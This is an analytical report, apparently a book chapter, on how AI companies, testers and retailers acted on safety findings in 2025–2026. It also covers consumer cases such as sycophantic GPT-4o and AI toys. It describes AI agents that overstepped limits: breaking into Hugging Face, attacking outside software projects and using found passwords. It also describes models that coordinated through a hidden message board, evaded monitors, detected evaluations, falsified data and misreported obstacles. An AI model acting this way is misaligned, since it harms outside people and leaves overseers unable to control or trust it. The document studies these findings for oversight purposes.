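In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face during testing. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents with their own models.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been working together for months before the breach, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only on the "highest risk workloads". It paused training for two weeks, extended its monitoring and tightened its security rules.

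AISI had an incident of its own the same month, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

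AISI had allowed internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. Although it exists to find dangerous capabilities, it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

OpenAI was by then preparing GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has critical ability if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

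OpenAI had already delayed a model over safety concerns in July 2025, when it postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because it could not take the model back after release (OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025)). But the 2026 slowdown may have been the first by a frontier developer specifically over hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

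The delay is also some evidence against the most pessimistic account of competition, in which no company slows down alone. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A delay could therefore have cost OpenAI more than usual, but this one was short. OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, and did so on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out critical ability.

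### GPT-6 Astra goes on sale

By the release date, OpenAI no longer doubted that Astra met the critical threshold. During OpenAI's investigation, the model had found flaws in a web browser and a hardened operating system and combined them to take control of the test machines. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside security-testing company Irregular, was slightly more cautious. It reported a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

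Crossing the threshold led to safeguards, as safety frameworks are generally meant to ensure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stronger protection against harmful hacking, training that made the model harder to trick, and a monitor that checks for misbehaviour whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools. OpenAI also released the model in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days". The strongest hacking abilities remained available only to a small group of trusted testers.

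Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's rollout with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Both companies gave defenders a head start, but OpenAI's was much shorter for the model as a whole, and OpenAI relied more on withholding particular abilities.

### What the UK institute found

AISI had tested Astra before its release to see whether it would repeat the behaviour of the July incidents. It gave the model a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every outside system, so Astra could not reach anything real. AISI also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them.

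On 28 September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs, while the older GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests.

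OpenAI kept selling Astra. The next day it added a system card appendix about dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra, so it was widening the model's use.

OpenAI knew the main result before it released the model, so this is not a case of a company ignoring a finding that came out only after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes AISI's test, in which Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. This rate and the one published after release may rest on different scenarios or definitions of an attack, so the later one doesn't show that Astra got worse. Sarah Gooding of the software-security company Socket also publicized the result soon after the launch in an article headlined *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which reported the scope violations alongside Astra's hacking scores.

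AISI's September post added the comparison with earlier models that OpenAI's summary of the test had left out. The summary mentioned that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders, but not that its predecessor did so much less often. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI was aware of the comparison on 3 September.

Clearer instructions reduced the attacks. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. In the September results, on the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, a plainer statement of the limits cut full attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A customer could make the same change by adding a sentence to the instructions, but they would have to think of it, and full attacks still occurred in 8% of runs on the hardest scenarios.

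Astra recognized that there might be a limit. In a subset of runs likely to provoke an attack, its written reasoning always considered what was in scope, yet it often went ahead. It tried to ask permission in 81% of cases. In 27%, it proceeded with only automated replies, sometimes after noting that no human had written them.

The best reason to discount the result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies the targets as fake, the test is much weaker evidence about real use. AISI accepted this but pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting out of scope. A model that attacks targets it identifies as fake is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real targets for fake ones.

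### Conflicting tests of the same behaviour

OpenAI's own tests had pointed the other way. On most of them, Astra respected limits much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a barrier such as a denied login (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden target planted in a very hard hacking exercise (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
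| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed an attack on an outside software project (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

*Share of test runs. The first three rows are at the models' highest reasoning setting, and the office figures are without the instructions that normally tell the model when to ask for approval.*

The third and fifth rows are the most puzzling, because both tests gave the model a hacking problem it was likely to fail and a forbidden way to succeed. One possible explanation is that AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. If two models start attacks equally often, the more skilled one will complete more of them and get a worse score. The shortcuts also differed. OpenAI placed its forbidden target in the test's own infrastructure, whereas AISI's scenarios involved outside projects, and a model can learn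 to leave the test infrastructure alone without learning to do the same for outside projects.

OpenAI built the planted-target test after the Hugging Face breach. It said it hadn't trained Astra on copies of the test, though Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The test is therefore a fair way to check whether that training generalises to a new situation, but the AISI result suggests that it generalised less well to a less familiar one.

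Apollo, another outside tester, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned, its written reasoning showed awareness that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that, because its access was so short and Astra showed this awareness so often, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

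OpenAI also estimated how Astra would behave in ordinary work by replaying 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools. In 34 of them, Astra did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as using, without asking, a password it had found. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 73. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 such actions, though OpenAI warned that its employees' work is not a direct guide to its customers' work.

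OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended on these comparisons. The company had found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning had, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. It released the model anyway, explaining that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to follow security and safety restrictions. By this reasoning, a company can accept weaker monitoring if the model is less likely to misbehave.

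AISI's comparison undermines only part of that argument. OpenAI still had the filters that AISI had switched off, and its monitor reads a model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning, but subtle sabotage can look like an honest mistake.

The visible response was a change to the wording of the system card, which OpenAI revised on 9 September to stress that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI didn't say whether critics had prompted the revision.

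### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its post, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the cancellation earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

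*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two internal evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting honestly what it had done. OpenAI had expected the new model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). That independence would have made both faults more serious, because users who check an agent less often depend more on what it tells them.

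This is one of the clearest cases of a finding stopping a release. OpenAI had planned a launch, then cancelled it after running its tests and publicly gave the results as its reason. The case shows that evaluation can change a decision, but it doesn't show that publication can, because the tests were OpenAI's own and were unpublished when it made the decision. AISI's post can't have caused the cancellation, because the press was already reporting it when the post came out. At most, AISI's earlier, private results may have made OpenAI pay more attention to scope.

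Without the newspaper report, outsiders might have learned much less, or nothing. Other frontier models may have been abandoned without the public knowing, like most of the abandoned projects in Chappidi and Singh's survey. If so, the public record would make companies' behaviour look worse than it is. The secrecy also makes the decision hard to assess, because nobody outside can compare GPT-6.1's scores with GPT-6's or see how bad a score would have to be to stop the next model.

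### Why the decisions differed

Both models had a problem with scope, but OpenAI released only GPT-6 Astra. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI trusted its own tests more than AISI's. GPT-6 Astra was an improvement on OpenAI's tests and GPT-6.1 Astra was a regression, so the two decisions were consistent.

The other strong responses of 2026 also began with findings from inside the company, including the restriction on Mythos and the August delay to Astra. This doesn't show that companies dismiss outsiders, because internal testers usually see a model earlier, when plans are easier to change, and can repeat a test until the result is clear. Separating the effect of who made a finding from the effect of when it arrived would require outside findings that reached a developer months before launch.

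A developer also loses less by acting on a regression than by acting on a fault in a new generation. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Had it cancelled GPT-6, they would have been left with GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI was trying to overtake Anthropic. In the earlier decision model, a developer withholds a system once the chance of serious harm exceeds B / (f × H). If H is 1,000, f is 1, and the developer loses 100 by cancelling a new generation but 20 by cancelling a minor update, the thresholds are 10% and 2%. A manager who put the chance of serious harm at 5.8% for both would ship the new generation and cancel the update, even though the evidence was equally strong.

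Safeguards may have mattered just as much. A company can filter requests for help with hacking or limit who can make them. A model's false account of its work is harder to filter, because it looks like a true one and the reader may have no other record. In its case for releasing GPT-6, OpenAI had also argued that the model behaved better than its predecessor and that this made up for weaker monitoring. It couldn't make that argument for a successor that behaved worse. OpenAI hasn't said it reasoned this way, but the cancellation follows naturally from what it wrote about GPT-6.

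OpenAI was also under pressure. Its models had recently broken into another company's systems, and its next model was more likely to overstep its instructions and less likely to admit it. A second breach would have been far more damaging than the first, especially for a company preparing to sell shares. In response to the first breach, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that could block even internal use of Astra models, so anyone who wanted to go ahead despite a bad result would have had to overrule a recent safety rule. But OpenAI was under the same pressure on 3 September, when it released GPT-6, so pressure can't be the whole explanation.

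A sceptic could add that the cancellation did OpenAI little harm and earned it favourable headlines. OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, only a week earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers faced a delay of about a month. But if OpenAI had wanted only good publicity, it would probably have announced the decision itself rather than confirming a newspaper's report.

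### GPT-6.2 Astra and the December hacking test

A regression doesn't always stop a release. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 over a similar honesty problem, but it released these models, with instructions added to its coding product, Codex, that substantially reduced the omissions.

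The fault may have been milder than GPT-6.1's, or easier to repair, but outsiders can't tell which without the GPT-6.1 results. The system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Both changes make a good score less reassuring.

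AISI published another alarming result on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which security specialists had reviewed and where nobody had deliberately left a way in. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that both models beat the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its attempts without human help, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the safeguards and had no security team defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start.

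Both models were already on sale, and by 5 December it was too early to judge the response. OpenAI may have little to respond to, because it had rated GPT-6 Astra critical three months earlier and built its safeguards on the assumption that the model could do this sort of thing. A test with the safeguards off confirms that assumption. A finding that someone could get past the safeguards in the public version would matter much more to whether the models should stay on sale.

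### METR's review of Anthropic

In October, Anthropic received a finding about its reasoning rather than a particular model. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

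Anthropic's models stayed in use, and on 9 November the company released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of model capabilities. Continuing to sell the July models was consistent with METR's review, since METR agreed that their risk was low. Releasing a stronger model is harder to reconcile with the review. If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, each more capable model weakens the case for safety unless the safeguards also improve. METR's conclusion therefore does not automatically apply to Fable 5.2, though it doesn't show that the new model is dangerous.

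### Findings and decisions compared

| Finding | Date | Decision | Competing explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: o1 sometimes tried to disable its oversight | December 2024 | OpenAI released it | Apollo thought catastrophe unlikely; nobody outside could hold up the release |
| Apollo: an early Claude Opus 4 was too deceptive to deploy | Published May 2025 | Anthropic repaired the model and released a later version | Apollo's advice worked; Anthropic would have repaired it anyway |
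| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview made a leap in hacking ability | April 2026 | Anthropic restricted it, then released a model of the same class with safeguards in June | Defenders needed time; a restricted release was also good publicity |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking ability | August 2026 | OpenAI slowed the release, then went ahead with safeguards and staged access | The safety framework worked; the recent breach made haste risky |
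| AISI: GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in simulations | In the system card on 3 September; fuller results on 28 September | OpenAI kept it on sale | OpenAI's own tests showed improvement; filters and clearer instructions reduced the risk; withdrawal would have been costly |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra on scope and honesty | Reported 28 September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled it | The faults were hard to guard against; a good substitute was already on sale; another breach would have been very damaging |
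| METR: Anthropic's risk was probably low, but its evidence was weak | October 2026 | Anthropic kept its models in use and released a stronger one | METR agreed with the conclusion; competition discouraged a pause |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra more often left out obstacles in two tests | November 2026 | OpenAI released it with added instructions | The fault was mild or repairable; OpenAI was reluctant to cancel twice |
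| AISI: both Astra models broke into its hardest test network | 1 December 2026 | No change by 5 December | Too little time had passed; OpenAI had already assumed this level of ability |

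## Consumer chatbots: tests published before the public outcry

Only specialists could run the tests that held back Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, but anyone can find a fault in a chatbot sold to the public and post a screenshot of it. Managers may then read about the fault in the news before their own staff have written it up. Four episodes from 2025 and 2026 help show how much difference this makes: an update to ChatGPT that flattered its users, sexualised images that people made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, companion chatbots that children used, and a talking teddy bear.

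### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, agreeing with people and praising them even when they were angry, mistaken or putting themselves at risk. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

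OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release. Automated tests looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares their reactions with other users'. Staff who know the models well tried it too, and some said it felt "slightly off", mostly in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than this vague worry and released the new version, which a week later it called "the wrong call".

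The users' approval deserved less weight than it got. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test also measured whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on it. A good score was therefore likely whether the update was an improvement or a mistake, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1 in the earlier decision model. The testers' unease came from a different kind of judgement and was worth more, but it wasn't expressed as a number, and OpenAI had no rule for acting on it.

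OpenAI already knew about the risk of sycophancy. It had discussed the problem in GPT-4o "for a while", its published rules for how models should behave discouraged sycophancy, and it was researching users' emotional reliance on the model. None of this work had yet produced a test that a new version had to pass. Outsiders couldn't make up for the missing test, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it.

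OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and Willison had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. The complaints probably drove the reversal, but OpenAI was also watching its own usage data, which might have led it to the same decision more slowly.

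OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Seventeen months later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception. The cancellation is consistent with the promise, although OpenAI had other reasons for caution by then.

### Grok's images of real people

Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, answers users on his social network, X. In late December 2025, people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. One image, of two girls who looked between 12 and 16, dates from 28 December, according to an apology that a user prompted Grok to write. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported on 2 January that xAI itself had said nothing for days. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised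 images in eleven days*, Musk had at first joined in, reposting pictures of himself and others in bikinis.

xAI introduced its first restriction on 9 January, limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers (Nolan, Fortune, 2026), after researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Subscribers could still make such images, and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still generated images for free. On 14 January the company announced that it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block some images by location, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*. After these changes, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated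 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate app could apparently still undress people.

The best-known measurement came out after both restrictions, so it can't have caused them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. With help from AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. This is the basis for the estimate of 3 million in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The definition included people in swimwear, so the estimate isn't a count of real people undressed without consent. The estimate of 23,000 images of children corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction.

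Three million images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day, so even with those reservations, a slow response allows a lot of harm. A biased hiring tool also does harm if it stays in use for another two weeks, but few products do harm this quickly.

An earlier campaign against Grok was about accuracy and bias. In October 2025, Public Citizen, a US consumer group, urged the White House budget office for at least the second time to suspend federal use of Grok on those grounds. The complaints may have damaged trust in xAI, but they weren't a warning about undressing people, and counting them as one would make the company look slower to respond than the evidence supports.

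Regulators moved at different speeds. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus. Britain's communications regulator warned in September 2026 that technology firms had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images (Ofcom, 2026). The regulator was still issuing updates on its Grok inquiry a month later, in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026), nine months after the company introduced its own restrictions.

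### Companion chatbots and children

A companion chatbot acts as a friend or partner. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion chatbot services, decided in October 2025 to bar children from its chatbots. Public Citizen welcomed the decision on 29 October but called it belated. The length of the delay depends on which earlier warning it is measured from, and a company that changes an age limit can be responding to tests, lawsuits and expected laws at once.

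An age limit also differs from the remedies OpenAI and xAI used because it excludes a group of users and leaves the product unchanged for everyone else. It suits a finding that a chatbot is unsafe for children in particular, provided the company can tell which users are children.

Deaths have increased the legal pressure on companies whose products children and vulnerable adults confide in. By November 2025 OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that long conversations with ChatGPT had led to suicides and other deaths. A lawsuit can make a company pay for more of the harm and may force it to hand over internal documents. Demand Progress, a campaign group, alleges that Meta's chief executive rejected parental controls for the company's AI. If that is right, better-publicised tests would have made little difference at Meta, because the person with the authority to approve a remedy had already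 decided against it.

Common Sense Media, one of the testers, rates media and technology for families. It later joined OpenAI, a company it might have tested, in backing a proposed California measure on young people's use of AI. The measure would require companies to assess risks every year and undergo independent audits for risks to children, with the audit results going to the state's attorney general. A developer that supports such a rule may accept the findings behind it, or may want to influence a rule it expects anyway.

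### A teddy bear off sale within a week

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has published a toy-safety report every year for four decades. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) was the first to include chatbot toys, and it covered tests of four. The worst was Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, which discussed sexual fetishes at length and said where to find knives. Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default, but it also explained how to light matches when the testers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral (Landymore, *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*), so the fault wasn't confined to one model.

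The testers were adults who steered the conversation, and they acknowledged that a child was unlikely to say "kink" to a teddy bear. But Kumma also introduced new sexual topics without being asked. For a toy sold to small children, proof that this can happen may be enough to justify acting, regardless of how often it happens.

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. The next day, it announced that OpenAI had cut off FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's policies (CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025)). FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but Futurism reports that it then suspended sales of its whole range and began a safety audit. On 24 November, FoloToy announced that it was restoring sales after "a full week of rigorous review". R.J. Cross, one of the testers, thought a week seemed short.

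A supplier can stop a product overnight by withdrawing, but only until the maker finds another supplier. After the Kumma bear lost access to OpenAI, a news report carried by LexisNexis found it on sale at the same price, now using a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

The fix seems to have worked. When PIRG tested Kumma again in 2026, the toy cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The improvement may have come from the week's review, the change of model or FoloToy's later work.

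### The year it took to reach the shops

When Kumma came off sale, Cross warned that people could still buy plenty of other AI toys. PIRG published another report in December 2025, and in January 2026 Common Sense Media reported that more than a quarter of AI toys' replies in its assessment were unsuitable for children (cited in Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). In March, PIRG found over 20 toys that used ChatGPT, although OpenAI says in its policies that the system isn't suitable for young children (da Costa, *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*). OpenAI had cut off the developer named in the November report, but that evidently hadn't kept its models out of other toys.

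PIRG tested Alilo's plastic bunny within weeks of testing the Kumma bear and found a similar fault. Alilo said in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". Eleven months later the bunny, marketed for children as young as three, was still giving sexually explicit answers and saying where to find bleach and knives. PIRG concluded that any fixes Alilo had made were not enough.

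PIRG's 2026 report came out in mid-November, and this time retailers reacted almost at once. By 20 November, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys it flagged (Belsky 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). On 23 November, more than 150 child-safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay asking them to stop selling all chatbot toys for children. On 2 December, Fairplay, a children's advocacy group behind the letter, announced that Amazon was removing most of them. Amazon said brands now needed its approval in advance.

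The letter may not explain Amazon's decision, because Amazon had removed the flagged toys before the letter arrived and the law was also changing. In September, California had passed a four-year moratorium on many such toys, starting on 1 January 2027. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon said it would not sell them there once the law took effect. Removing them everywhere a month early cost Amazon less than doing so a year before would have, though it gave up part of the Christmas season.

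Amazon's removals were also less selective than the findings. The Miko 3, a robot for children aged 5 to 10, had improved since PIRG's earlier tests: it protested less when a child ended a conversation, and parents could turn its chatbot off. Miko's toys still disappeared from Amazon along with the others, according to Giella (2026) in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. A company gains little from fixing its product if retailers then remove the whole category.

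Regulators can act on a toy with a chemical fault before there is a public outcry, because they can check it against a set limit. Murray and colleagues note that US rules limit lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and that the safety regulator issued 498 violation notices for toys in the first half of 2025. Nobody had set a comparable limit for what a toy may say.

### Comparing the lags

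| Case | Start of the clock | Further published findings before the change | First real change | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Full release, 25 April 2025 | None; staff had voiced doubts privately | New instructions on 27 April, then a rollback | 2 days |
| Grok's images | Image of two girls, 28 December 2025 | Researchers' hourly counts | Paying users only, 9 January 2026; wider block on 14 January | 12 days; 17 to the wider block |
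| Kumma | PIRG's report, 13 November 2025 | None | OpenAI's cut-off, public on 14 November | 1 day |
| AI toys at Amazon | PIRG's report, 13 November 2025 | At least four | Flagged toys gone by 20 November 2026; most others going by 2 December | About 372 days; 384 to the wider removal |

The short lags depend partly on the starting date chosen. Amazon's wider removal came nine days after the coalition's letter, a shorter lag than for xAI's first restriction, but more than a year after the first PIRG report. GPT-4o's lag would also look longer if measured from when OpenAI began discussing sycophancy.

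OpenAI acted quickly in April largely because it could easily restore the previous version of GPT-4o. Everyone had been using that version a few days earlier, so restoring it carried little risk and removed nothing users had come to depend on. xAI had no equivalent version to restore. It could have switched image editing off, but chose to keep it for paying users.

What happened to Kumma depended on OpenAI's position as its supplier. One small toymaker's business was worth almost nothing to OpenAI, so B in the decision model was tiny. A headline about its model and a child's bear could do real damage, especially as OpenAI had announced a partnership with the toy company Mattel that year. FoloToy had far more to lose from stopping sales. Alilo's bunny suggests that a frightening headline alone would not have been enough to make a small seller stop. Its maker promised a review after similar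 criticism, and the toy was still on the market the following year.

In these cases, a company's first response seems to have depended more on how much it stood to lose by stopping than on whether there were identifiable victims. Grok's victims were real women and children, many of whom could recognise themselves, yet xAI responded more slowly than OpenAI or FoloToy. FoloToy took Kumma off sale without a child first being hurt. Victims may still affect what happens later, since they can sue and testify.

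### Did the earlier findings prepare the ground?

Findings that seem to change nothing may still make a later response possible. In the toy case, Blackburn and Blumenthal, two US senators from opposite parties, cited PIRG's December report in a letter asking what happens to the data that toys collect, and a U.S. Senate (2026) letter in March also drew on the group's tests. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the dozens of toys Amazon removed had come up in tests by PIRG or NBC News. Amazon could act quickly because those tests had already identified the problem toys.

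PIRG's reputation may also have helped. PIRG said its toy reports had led to more than 150 recalls and other enforcement actions over three decades (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, 2016). That record gives a retailer reason to take its calls seriously, an advantage that an academic with a first paper on chatbots doesn't have.

The other cases support this reading less well. Kumma came off sale after PIRG's first tests of AI toys, so its withdrawal didn't depend on earlier findings about them. At OpenAI, earlier discussions of sycophancy probably helped staff recognise the problem and explain it within days, but they hadn't stopped the release. For Grok, the dates fit a response to public pressure in January 2026, and the previous autumn's complaints were about a different issue. At Amazon, earlier findings seem to have influenced what the company removed more than when it acted.

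### Outcries that didn't lead to withdrawal

All four episodes are well known because people were outraged, so they can't show how often outrage leads to changes or how often a finding is enough without it. A history built from scandals would miss cases like the Miko 3, whose maker improved behaviour that PIRG had criticised, although there was no scandal like the one over Kumma. Nobody knows whether the criticism caused the improvement.

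eBay received the same letter as Amazon on the same day, signed by the same groups. As of 3 December, Fairplay said that eBay had not taken the same action. Ten days is too short to call that a refusal, and many of eBay's sellers are private individuals whose listings are harder to approve in advance. But the same outcry, with the same evidence attached, had so far produced a withdrawal at one company and a statement at the other.

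Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, also drew protests in autumn 2025. On 10 November, Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI take it off public release. OpenAI had already told a trade group with copyright complaints that it was "engaging directly with studios and rightsholders" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025), and it kept Sora 2 available during those talks. Three days after Public Citizen's demand, PIRG published its report on Kumma, and OpenAI cut off FoloToy, the outside company that made the bear, within a day.

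## Testimony from inside organisations

Dates alone don't explain why OpenAI acted at once over the Kumma bear but not over Sora 2. People inside an organisation can say more about what happened to a finding after it reached a manager, but they also have a stake in how those events are described. Someone who lost an argument about a launch may remember it as an ignored warning, especially if something later went wrong, while a spokesperson will probably describe the same argument as a careful review.

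### Staff who worked on responsible AI

Two interview studies from before the spread of AI agents describe the daily work in the most detail. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, all of whom worked on the fairness or accountability of AI products. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who did or had done such work at technology companies. Both teams found some interviewees through referrals. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. These refusals could bias the results either way, since people with the worst stories may have been the most afraid to talk, and contented people may have seen little point in talking.

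The obstacles they described fit all four explanations for inaction. The first row of the table comes from Rakova and colleagues, and the other rows come from Ali and colleagues.

| Obstacle | What interviewees described | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No clear owner | People who raised bias ran into the question "Whose job is this?" | Attention |
| Reorganisations | An intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't learn what others had already tried | Attention |
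| No agreed target | Engineers asked whether 80% or 85% was fair enough, and often there was no clear answer | Ambiguity |
| Launch dates and revenue targets | Vice-presidents gained nothing by holding up a colleague's launch | Incentives |
| Late review | Ethics staff often saw a model only after its training, when changes were hardest | Cost of action |

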